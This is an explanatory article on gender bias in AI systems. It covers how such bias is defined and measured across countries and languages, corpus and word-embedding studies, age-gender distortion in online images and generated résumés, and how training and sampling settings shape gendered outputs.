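# Gender bias in AI outputs across regions and languages

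## What gender bias in AI outputs means and how it is measured

Gender bias in AI outputs is a skew in how AI systems portray or treat people of different genders. It can appear in what a system writes, translates, draws, ranks or recommends, and its measured size and even direction can depend on how researchers test for it. For example, a language model (a system that produces text by predicting likely next words) tends to answer that women usually work as cooks, but when asked for a film script about a cook, it usually makes the character a man. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked*, measured this gap across five general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Cooks were 16% male in the direct answers and 79% male in the generated media, though a faulty Yoruba translation of "cook" makes the exact figures a little uncertain.

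The question about cooks is a direct-question test, in which researchers ask a model about gender or make it choose between gendered options. The script request is an open-ended test. Researchers ask for a story or other text without mentioning gender, then record the gender that appears. Studies of hiring and pay often use a paired audit, in which researchers submit the same case twice, changing only the gender, and compare the results. Companies replace their models every few months, so any result applies only to the version tested and the date of the test.

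### Norms, stereotypes and harms

A gender norm is a society's shared expectation about what women and men do or should do, as distinct from a personal attitude. Cislaghi and Heise (2019), in *Gender norms and social norms*, use smoking as an example. Disliking cigarettes is an attitude, while believing that your friends expect you to smoke is a norm. They also separate beliefs about what other people do from beliefs about what other people approve of. Surveys for AI research may measure only one of these. Kazemi and colleagues asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who "most often" does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country. The answers describe perceived behaviour, and someone who says that women do most of the grocery shopping may well think that men should do more of it.

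A gender stereotype is a generalised belief that links a trait, job or role to one gender. *Stereotypes*, by the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), describes two common forms. One assumes that everyone in a category has the same gender, for example that all company directors are men and all secretaries are women. The other assigns a single trait to a whole gender, as in "boys don't cry". Stereotypes can also express norms. The United Nations definition in the Luxembourg government's *Stereotypes* includes both the roles that women and men have and those they "ought to" have.

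Researchers divide the harm from gender bias into two kinds. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group or leaves it out. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that women made up 1% to 18% of the scientists that text-to-image models drew, compared with 48% of scientists in US labour statistics. Allocative harm comes from how a system distributes jobs, money, care or other goods. For example, a screening tool causes allocative harm if it proposes a lower salary for Maria than for Mario on the same CV.

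Representational and allocative harm need separate evidence, but the literature has often blurred the two. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers justified studying stereotyped word associations by citing hypothetical effects on CV filtering, which they never measured. Blodgett and colleagues argue that such studies don't need this justification, because language is one of the means by which societies maintain their hierarchies, and representational harm therefore matters in its own right.

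### Where a norm can enter a system

Bias first enters through the corpus, the large body of text or images from which a model learns. Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads UN Women's work on digital technologies, told UN News (2026) that models absorb bias from decades of text that associated women with home and family and men with business and career. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of bias that can arise at this stage. Historical bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a system should reflect, so even accurate data can contain it. Representation bias arises when developers define and sample the population the data should cover.

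In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from the corpus. If "he" follows "the engineer said" more often than "she" does, a model that predicts the text well will favour "he". Post-training then uses examples and human or machine ratings to shape how the model answers. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili version of Meta's Llama 3, was post-trained on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. Of the eight models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, it was the only one whose stories leaned more female than its direct answers. The stories from N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same base, leaned more male. The result for UlizaLlama3 is borderline statistically significant, so it suggests that the post-training data had an effect but does not establish it.

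The prompt language, the language a user or tester uses to address the system, can change a finished model's output. In the same study, stories about Indian characters were 84% male under Hindi prompts and 51% male under English prompts, with each story of no clear gender counted as half male.

The product built around a model can also affect gender bias. A company can insert instructions that users never see, and in the same experiments an instruction to represent genders in a balanced way pushed seven of the eight models too far towards women. Ad delivery, a platform's automatic choice of which eligible users see an advertisement, can result in women and men seeing different job offers even when the text contains no gendered words. When a system only gives advice, its effect depends on how people act on it, which developers rarely model.

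### Four yardsticks for calling an output biased

A researcher who calls an output biased is comparing it with something. Blodgett and colleagues found that even researchers studying the same task often meant different things by "bias", and that many papers did not state why the behaviour was harmful or to whom. Most studies of gender bias use one of four comparisons.

The simplest reference is equal shares, which counts any departure from half women and half men as bias. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the emotions that models infer from image captions after the person's gender is changed. The paper justifies the 50:50 split on the grounds that nobody has an objective distribution of emotions by gender and that a fixed reference allows comparison across categories. It does not claim that women and men express every emotion equally often.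 The argument is weaker for occupations, because figures on their gender distribution exist.

Those figures come from official statistics, and researchers can use them to identify amplification, which means that an output is more skewed by gender than the data or population it is compared with. The size of the measured gap depends on which reference figure is used. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the reference for "cleaner" is 46% women, an average of two US job categories. Women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. The image models drew 8% to 20% women, which is 9 to 21 percentage points too few by the janitors' figure and 69 to 81 too few by the housekeepers'. The way reference figures are collected can also introduce error. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses US and global labour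 figures to check that its supposedly male and female professions depart from parity, but four language models retrieved those figures, which adds a possible source of error.

Surveys of local people can fill some of the gaps in official statistics. They can cover household tasks, as well as countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, for which Kazemi and colleagues had no comparable occupational statistics. Survey answers and official statistics both count as human baselines, which are figures from a population that researchers compare outputs against. But a survey records only the perceptions of the people who took part. The 695 respondents were recruited through Facebook advertisements, tended to be younger, more urban and more educated than their compatriots, and included only 30 Americans. They did not provide headcounts, so the researchers converted their answers to percentages by counting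 "most often men" as 75% male, which they acknowledge is an assumption. Some studies use more than one baseline. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares the same generated stories with people's ratings of how male or female an occupation seems and with the US labour force.

Testing whether a model treats identical cases equally requires no population figures. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines bias as a statistically significant difference between female, male and non-binary candidates in whether a model would hire them, whether it rates them as qualified, or what pay it proposes. Its bias score is based on p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect. Because p-values depend on the number of trials as well as the size of the gap, a trivial difference in pay will register as strong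 bias if the test is repeated enough times.

A hypothetical occupation shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs, local people estimate that women hold 35%, and 10% of the characters a model generates in that occupation are women. The developer then adjusts the model until 28% of the characters are women.

| Yardstick | Reference | Model writes 10% women | Model writes 28% women |
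|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too few | 22 points too few |
| Official statistics | 20% | 10 points too few | 8 points too many |
| Local survey | 35% | 25 points too few | 7 points too few |
| Equal treatment | None | Needs a paired audit | Needs a paired audit |

When women make up 10% of the outputs, all the population figures show a shortage of women, but the largest shortage is four times the smallest. At 28%, some figures show a shortage and others an excess, because the share is above the labour-market figure but below the one based on local opinion. More data cannot settle which of these two figures a remedy should aim for.

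### Correlation and Cohen's d

Studies that cover many roles or traits can condense the comparison into a single number, the correlation r. It compares two lists of figures, such as the share of women in each occupation according to a survey and according to a model, and runs from −1 to +1. When the two lists are plotted against each other, +1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means there is no straight-line relation, and −1 means the points lie on a falling straight line.

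Kazemi and colleagues used correlation (r) to check their survey against official statistics for 12 occupations. The US answers matched the statistics closely (+0.95). The Indian answers had a correlation of +0.42, which could easily be chance with only 12 occupations. For five formal jobs, including doctor and engineer, the Indian figure rose to +0.89. The mismatch was in informal work, where labour surveys undercount women. A low r can therefore result from errors in the official statistics.

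A high r can also hide a skew, because r does not measure differences in overall level. If women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of three occupations in a survey but 0%, 30% and 60% in a model's outputs, the correlation is +1 even though the model underrepresents women by 20 percentage points in each occupation.

Cohen's d measures the distance between two groups' averages in units of their spread. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, calculate it as

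d = (average for women − average for men) ÷ (average of the two standard deviations),

where the standard deviation expresses how widely scores scatter around their average. If women average 3.6 on a five-point scale, men average 3.3 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.6, then d is 0.5. On Emotionality, a personality trait that includes anxiety and sentimentality, the human data give a d of 0.41 for South Korea and 0.98 for the United States. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread, that would place about 66% of Korean women and 84% of American women above the average man of their country. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested in Korean in January 2026, reached 2.04, equivalent to about 98%.

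The comparison is limited because the human figures come from people describing themselves, whereas the model described an invented candidate and was given no personal detail except the candidate's sex. The spread in the human figures is the variation among people, while the spread in the model's figures is the variation among 400 runs of one prompt. If the model's answers vary little between runs, the small spread inflates d even when the averages are close.

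### Why results change with country and language

Gender norms for jobs vary by country. In the four-country survey, Americans saw secretary as a strongly female job, while Indians saw it as a male one. Hairdressing was strongly female in the United States and close to neutral in India. A model that always writes secretaries as women would therefore match the American view and contradict the Indian one.

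In languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish and Hindi, nouns, adjectives or verbs take gendered forms. English "nurse" leaves the person's gender open, while Spanish normally requires *enfermero* or *enfermera*. Many such languages use the masculine for mixed groups or for a person of unknown gender, a convention called the masculine generic. This makes it harder to count references to men in a text, because *los médicos* may mean male doctors or doctors in general. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) evaluates how far language models perpetuate the convention.

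Grammatical gender can affect the prompt too. One Hindi prompt from Kazemi and colleagues asks for a script showing an Indian *vyakti* ("person") as a doctor, but uses a masculine verb form, *dikhaaya gaya*, which may contribute to the male skew in Hindi. Grammar does not explain the whole pattern, however. Stories in Yoruba, which has no grammatical gender, also turned sharply male, while stories in Hausa, which does have it, showed no clear shift.

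The amount of training text is the last and least well documented source of variation. When a language has little text online, a single genre can make up a large share of it. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that scripts and subtitles from Nollywood, the Nigerian film industry, dominate public narrative text in Yoruba. They cite an analysis of 232 Nollywood films that found only 18% of female characters had paid work. A link to model outputs is plausible, but they did not measure the models' training text, so it remains an inference.

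### What counting only women and men leaves out

Most studies record only two genders. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews 189 papers on AI bias, of which 151 examine gender. Of those, 138 treat it as strictly binary, and 114 of the 138 mention this as a limitation. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier survey of 176 articles, over 93% of which treated gender as binary.

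The reasons for using only two gender categories are largely practical. Labelled datasets often contain only two, as do the labour statistics and film studies used as baselines. In translation, *What the Harm?* (2024) uses only feminine and masculine forms because non-binary forms are not yet standardised in its target languages, and unfamiliar forms would have confounded its measurements of the effort needed to correct a text.

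Measures that compare only women and men miss some harms. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes models that reproduce the misgendering and erasure of non-binary people. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* objects that tests tying "he" and "she" to particular bodies rely on an assumption that excludes many transgender people. And if the standard is equal shares, a thousand stories with 500 women and 500 men would score as perfectly unbiased even though none has a non-binary character.

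## Measurements of the text and images that models learn from

A corpus can be gender-biased in two ways. Men may appear in it more often than women, or women and men may appear near different kinds of words, for example women near words about family and men near words about work. Researchers can find the first kind of bias by counting. To measure the second, they usually turn words into coordinates and calculate how close they are to each other.

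### Counting women and men

A common method for English text counts words from two short lists, one with *he*, *him*, *man* and *boy* and the other with *she*, *her*, *woman* and *girl*. Translated lists do not work for Spanish, where every noun has a gender but only some nouns refer to people. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) therefore used OpenAI's GPT models to pick out the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, mark those that referred to people and give their grammatical gender. The paper found between four and six masculine references to people for every feminine one in four widely used Spanish datasets. In English translations of the same texts, the ratio was between 1 and 3.5 to one.

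The masculine generic contributes to the difference, because the method counts *doctores* as male even if half the doctors are women. Derner and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that Spanish writers can name both genders (*doctoras y doctores*), so using only the masculine underrepresents women. Their ratio still doesn't measure how many men and women the texts describe, but a model trained on such text learns from four to six masculine forms for every feminine one.

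In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the gender of people in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The software found almost 200 million people large enough to classify and labelled each one as male, female, mixed or unclear. Two people checked 648 of the labels and found no case in which the software had labelled a man as female or a woman as male, although it sometimes based the label on clothing when most of the person was hidden. Men in these images appear with crime-related and negative content more often than expected.

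Neither count covers the corpus of a current leading model. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* notes that AI companies are secretive about their training methods. Outsiders therefore cannot run the same counts on those corpora or compare the languages in them.

### Word embeddings and the association test

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's position in a space, often with several hundred dimensions. An algorithm sets the positions by learning to predict words from the words around them, so words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. For example, "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "banana" (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020). The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

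Suppose a space has only two dimensions, with "he" at (0.8, 0.6), "she" at (0.6, 0.8) and "engineer" at (0.96, 0.28). Each of these points is at distance 1 from the origin, so the cosine is simply the sum of the products of the coordinates:

engineer and he: 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.94

engineer and she: 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80

"Engineer" is therefore closer to "he" by 0.14. A "nurse" at (0.28, 0.96) would be closer to "she" by the same amount. Subtracting the coordinates of "she" from those of "he" gives (0.2, −0.2), an arrow pointing from female to male. This arrow is the gender direction, and a word's position along it measures how male or female the word is. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues popularised the idea in 2016 with an embedding trained on Google News. Their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, is named after the kind of analogy such embeddings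 produce.

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares whole groups of words. With invented similarities for four gendered words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| man | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| she | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
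| woman | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The average difference is +0.15 for the male words and −0.15 for the female words, so the gap is 0.30. Dividing it by the standard deviation of all four differences (0.18) gives an effect size of about 1.6. To check whether a gap that large could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the words between the male and female groups many times and count how often the gap is at least as large.

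The effect size reaches its maximum of about 2 when all the male words have one score and all the female words have another. It mostly measures how cleanly the two groups separate. If every difference in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would be the same. Caliskan and colleagues obtained 1.81 and 1.89 for the link between men and careers in two English embeddings. The scores of the male and female words therefore hardly overlapped, but one can tell little from these values about how far apart they were.

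Embeddings capture gender associations that people recognise. Lewis and Lupyan compared the gender scores of 4,671 English words with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine the words were. The correlation was 0.63 for an embedding trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for one trained on Wikipedia. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used embeddings to study a century of writing and found that gender stereotypes had weakened.

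### Comparisons across languages

*How Language Shapes Prejudice Against Women*, by DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra, is the broadest comparison, covering 45 languages. It used word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, to measure how close male and female words were to pleasant words such as "love" and unpleasant ones such as "poverty". Young (2020) reports in *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* that, in Common Crawl, male words had more positive associations than female words in 19 of the 28 languages with grammatical gender and in none of the 17 without it.

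In the French web text, male words were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones by 0.045, but female words by only 0.006. In English, the figures were 0.008 for male words and 0.006 for female words. Female words had the same slight association with pleasant words in both languages, so the larger gender gap in French came from the stronger association between male words and pleasant ones.

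The split was less clear in Wikipedia, where three of the languages classed as genderless (English, Esperanto and Estonian) also favoured men and Korean favoured women. Grammatical gender accounted for 21% of the variation between languages in Wikipedia and 30% in Common Crawl, and the link persisted after the researchers controlled for language family and for the development and gender equality of the countries where the languages are spoken. The classification is debatable, because DeFranza and colleagues count Dutch as a gendered language although its two genders, common and neuter, do not correspond to masculine and feminine.

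Lewis and Lupyan examined whether associations in text match those that people hold. They compared embeddings for 25 languages with Implicit Association Test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. In the test, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. Someone who is quicker when male words share a key with career words than when they share one with family words is said to implicitly associate men with careers. Speakers of languages whose Wikipedia text linked men more strongly with careers tended to have stronger implicit associations (r = 0.48). With only 25 languages, the plausible range for that correlation is 0.11 to 0.74.

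Grammatical gender made no reliable difference to people's implicit associations, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. A better predictor was the share of 20 job titles with separate male and female forms, such as "waiter" and "waitress" (r = 0.57). A language can have grammatical gender and still use many neutral titles, such as French *juge* ("judge").

These results do not contradict the 45-language study, because one tested how pleasant the words around women and men are and the other tested whether speakers link men with careers. Neither study establishes whether language causes stereotypes or reflects them. Lupyan told Carnegie Mellon University that the link between a language's text and its speakers' test results persisted under various controls, which suggests that language influences people. But a culture with strong stereotypes could equally produce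 both the text and the test results. Everyone also took the implicit test in English, and what people openly said about gender and careers did not reliably correlate with their language's text. Speakers of genderless languages can still be biased, and Wössner (2026), in *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, cites research that found a male bias among speakers of Turkish and Finnish.

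### Whether grammar alone can produce the association

In Spanish the moon is feminine (*la luna*) and the sun is masculine (*el sol*), while in German the genders are reversed, so no social stereotype explains the genders in both languages. But *luna* and *mujer* ("woman") take the same articles and adjective endings, so an algorithm that positions words according to the words around them will place the two closer together.

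McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, measured how strongly grammatical gender affects word embeddings. They trained embeddings on subtitles of the same 5,700 films and programmes in four languages, so that differences in content could not explain the results. In both German and Spanish, the association of grammatically masculine nouns for objects with male words, and of feminine ones with female words, had an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum. The association of men with careers and women with family had an effect size of 1.6 in English but only 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, and neither the German nor the Spanish result was statistically significant.

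They then replaced every word with its dictionary form, which removes most gender marking. The grammatical association almost disappeared, which supports the view that it came from articles and endings rather than meaning. But the procedure also changed English "she" to "he", and the English association between men and careers shrank, so the procedure can erase social associations along with grammatical ones.

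*Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages* reports the same effect in 26 languages, including for objects whose grammatical gender differs between languages, such as "spoon", which is masculine in Italian (*cucchiaio*) and feminine in Spanish (*cuchara*). *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) found that nouns of the same gender cluster together and that careful preparation of the training text can remove the effect.

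This is a serious problem for the 45-language comparison. Its pleasant words include "pleasure" and "honour", which are masculine in French (*plaisir*, *honneur*), and its unpleasant words include "sickness" and "poverty", which are feminine (*maladie*, *pauvreté*). Adjectives such as "happy" need a gendered form in translation, and the dictionary form is masculine (*heureux*). If the pleasant words are masculine more often than the unpleasant words across the full lists, French text could score as prejudiced even if its writers described women and men identically. Controlling for a country's development or gender equality does not help, because the problem is in the vocabulary. Lewis and Lupyan reduced it by comparing words of matching gender, pairing *hombre* ("man") with *niños* ("boys" or "children") and *mujer* ("woman") with *niñas* ("girls").

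Grammatical gender does not explain all of the bias, though. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) defines one direction in the embedding for grammatical gender and another for the gender of people, and still finds bias in Spanish and French. Researchers are now trying to separate the two in newer models, where a word's position depends on the sentence around it, as in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026).

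### Age and gender in online images and text

Stereotypes about age are easier to check against facts than most, because people have a real age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) made use of this in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. They collected the top Google images for 3,495 English words for kinds of people, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and for searches such as "female doctor". Three people judged the gender and age group of each face. The study also used existing collections from Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr, YouTube and the wider web, for a total of nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Women were younger than men in every collection.

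| Images | Source of the ages | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|
| Google, kinds of people | Human judgement | 0.37 of an age group |
| Wikipedia, kinds of people | Human judgement | 0.71 of an age group |
| IMDb, celebrities | Dates of birth | 6.5 years |
| Google, celebrities | Dates of birth | 5.4 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | Dates of birth | 3.3 years |

The age groups vary in width from 6 to 20 years, so the first two results do not convert neatly into years. The celebrity figures rule out the possibility that people simply misjudge women's ages. The entertainment industry's preference for hiring and promoting younger women partly explains these figures, so the photographs may accurately reflect who is famous.

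For ordinary jobs, the researchers used the US census as a benchmark, which shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. The census doesn't break down age by gender for each occupation, so they grouped 867 occupations into five broad industries. In sales, and in production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men were older in Google's images of the same industries. The gender and age patterns in the images and the census correlated at only 0.13.

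The paper's claim that the age gap is widest in high-status, well-paid jobs has weaker support. The correlation between an occupation's perceived status and the chance that men looked older was 0.08, so status accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlation for earnings was 0.11. The p-value for status is tiny, but its test statistic suggests that it was calculated from the roughly 20,000 individual ratings of status rather than the 867 occupations. With 867 data points, a correlation of 0.08 would have a p-value of about 0.02. The finding that women look younger does not depend on these correlations.

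Cosmetics and photo filters might make women look younger in pictures but cannot affect text, so Guilbeault and colleagues built a gender direction and an age direction in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, released by OpenAI in 2019, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (r = 0.87). "Intern" and "secretary" were at the young, female end and "chairman of the board" at the old, male end. This correlation is far higher than those for images, but both scales come from the same model, whereas the image study compared Google with outside data. The other eight models gave similar results. Their training data dates from 2013 to 2023, and most are old systems such as Word2Vec and BERT, though they include GPT-4.

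### The Googling experiment

To find out whether the images affect people's beliefs, the researchers ran an experiment with 459 Americans in November 2023. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same age estimates.

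Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) takes this as how much Google searches widen the perceived age gap. But the study randomized only whether participants searched for occupations or for apples. Participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who thinks of a job as young and female may well choose a picture of a young woman.

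Control participants who thought an occupation was mostly female already estimated its workers to be 2.2 years younger than those who thought it was mostly male did. Searching for images widened this gap by 0.8 years. Control participants also gave a higher ideal age for new hires in occupations they thought were more male (r = 0.58).

### ChatGPT's résumés

The last part of the paper examines outputs. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations using 16 female and 16 male names. They made 20 requests for each combination of occupation and name, producing 34,560 résumés. The résumés for women listed ages 1.6 years lower, graduation dates 1.3 years later and 0.9 fewer years of experience than those for men.

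Press accounts give different résumé totals because they count different sets. Stanford University's "more than 34,500" covers the résumés for which the researchers supplied names. *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, in Science News, gives the number per gender, "almost 17,300", which is half of that. Science Media Centre Spain's "nearly 40,000" also includes two sets without supplied names. The paper's analysis of résumé scores uses 39,560 résumés.

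Those scores, which the same model gave on a scale of 1 to 100, rose with the applicant's age, and rose faster for men. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men, so Science News's summary that the model ranked women as less qualified is too simple. Each year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.6 points over a 40-year career. The model was grading résumés it had written itself and, unlike in a paired audit, the women's résumés listed less experience. That difference may explain some of the gap in scores.

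The age gap in the résumés clearly does not match the US workforce, but the benchmark and the participants were American, and the prompts asked for jobs in the United States. Google image searches from six cities around the world gave similar results, though the study has no census figures from other countries. The same résumés might be accurate in a country where working women are younger than working men. GPT-4o mini is also several generations behind current models.

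### Why a corpus cannot explain a particular output

ChatGPT made women younger in résumés, as the web does, but this match does not show that web data caused the pattern. Guilbeault and colleagues did not have the model's training data and leave the mechanism to future research. The résumés could reflect text about women at work, text about the names themselves, or the ratings used in post-training.

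Open training data lets researchers test how closely a model's bias follows the contents of its dataset. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often men and women appear in LAION images whose captions mention a given category, then fitted a straight line between those counts and the gender bias of two models trained on such data. The line predicted 60% to 70% of the bias. This is strong evidence that the composition of a dataset matters, but it describes a pattern across many categories and does not show which images led a model to draw a particular man.

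Models can match their training data much less closely for individual words than they do overall. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines systems that translate speech into languages where the speaker's gender affects the wording. The researchers had the training corpus, so they could check whether the systems chose the gender that was more common there for each term. Both the corpus and the translations were mostly masculine, but none of the systems closely followed the corpus's pattern for individual terms. A term that was usually feminine in the corpus could still be masculine in the translation. To show that particular text caused an output, researchers would have to change the text, retrain the model and compare the results.

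## How training turns patterns in data into outputs

Each time a language model predicts a word during pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually follows more probable. Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences in which a pronoun refers to an engineer, 70 with "he" and 30 with "she", and nothing else in the sentences hints at gender. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the model always gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the rest, the average penalty is

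−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.61 when q is 0.7 (the minimum) and 0.76 when q is 0.9. A model that fits the text well therefore gives "he" a probability of about 0.7. Overstating or understating the skew raises the penalty, so a perfect fit would reproduce the skew without amplifying it.

Real models use the same parameters for all words instead of keeping a separate tally for each job, so the probabilities for engineers also depend on text about programmers and mechanics, and on the rest of the prompt. This may be why the speech translation systems in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* did not follow their training data term by term.

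### From probabilities to words

To write text, a program has to pick one word from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly it favours the likelier words. With only two options, where "he" has probability p, the share of texts with "he" is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| Setting | Calculation for p = 0.7 | Male engineers |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) | 70% |
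| T = 0.5 | 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) | 84% |
| T = 0.3 | 0.305 ÷ (0.305 + 0.018) | 94% |
| Always the likeliest word | None | 100% |

A model that has accurately learned the patterns in its training text can thus produce only male engineers. The formula exaggerates any majority, whether male or female, and leaves an even split unchanged. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that lower temperatures produced more female characters in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In most of the occupations tested, women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of US workers.

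The effect on whole stories is often weaker than the table suggests, because a character's gender rarely depends on one choice between two words. It may come from a first name or from details written before any pronoun. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, generated over three million texts with the first OLMo 7B and two post-trained versions of it. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 or excluding unlikely words barely changed the gender shares in the original model's texts, although such settings did matter in the post-trained versions.

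*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small change for Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model. Always choosing the most likely word raised the share of female protagonists from 78.6% to 81.7%. Both percentages combine stories about 60 occupations, so increases in mostly female jobs may have cancelled out decreases in mostly male ones.

The way a model picks words has a much larger effect in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When Che and colleagues asked one such model, LLaDA-8B, for stories about a manager, it gave a female protagonist a probability of 66%. At their temperature of 0.5, the temperature formula would raise this to 79%. But only 21% of the finished stories had a female manager. The model and the prompts stayed the same, so the procedure for filling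 the blanks must have caused the reversal.

LLaDA's default procedure draws a candidate word for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probability. If "she" is the less likely pronoun, the program will more often discard it and draw again. This favours the majority, so it cannot explain why a female majority became a minority. The cause is probably the order in which the program fills the blanks. It starts with those it is most certain about, and the researchers found that this tends to produce male-leaning context before the first pronoun. For prompts where the model was close to evenly split, 55% of protagonists were male when the program filled one blank per step, and 80% were male at the faster setting of four blanks per step.

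### Experiments that change the training text

Most evidence linking training text to outputs is correlational. Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones, led by "homemaker" at 85% female. The model's outputs followed the same pattern across occupations, with slightly fewer women than the text. This fits the engineer example, but jobs that appear with more male words also differ in other ways, such as how often and in what kinds of text people write about them.

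An early experiment confirmed that the bias comes from training, not from the model's design. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) compared trained versions of GPT-2 with one whose parameters were still random, and the random one had much smaller gender effects. The comparison could not show which properties of the training text cause the bias.

Retraining a large model on altered text can show this but is expensive, so some researchers repeat only part of the training. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models of the same name, repeated the last 7% of training for four of them, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Bias fell in all four models on WinoBias, a test in which a model has to link a pronoun to one of two jobs. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypical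 pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Because the change affected masculine pronouns everywhere, including in sentences unrelated to work, the experiment shows that the overall frequency of pronouns affects the model, but not how much their pairing with particular jobs contributes.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change. They identified jobs for which OLMo 2 answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and incorrectly when it did not. They swapped the pronouns only in documents that mentioned those jobs, then repeated a short stretch of early training. As a control, they repeated the same stretch with the original text, because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. The swap reduced the accuracy gap in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter models, for stereotypically male and female jobs alike.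 This is good evidence that the documents contribute to the bias, though the researchers conclude that they are not its only cause. Earlier text and documents that never name the job could also contribute.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained a small model similar to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, from scratch. Their corpus of about 100 million words had twice as many male terms as female ones. To balance it, they added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The extra text alone might have changed the results, so they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Bias fell clearly with the balanced corpus and only slightly with the duplicates.

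Removing toxic and hateful sentences, about 3% of the corpus, also reduced the measured bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. So a corpus with equal numbers of men and women could still produce a biased model.

How researchers add the reversed sentences also affects the result. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) compared two methods, either training BERT from scratch on original and reversed sentences or training a finished model further on reversed sentences alone. The second method changed the associations more, but sometimes so much that the model linked jobs to the opposite gender.

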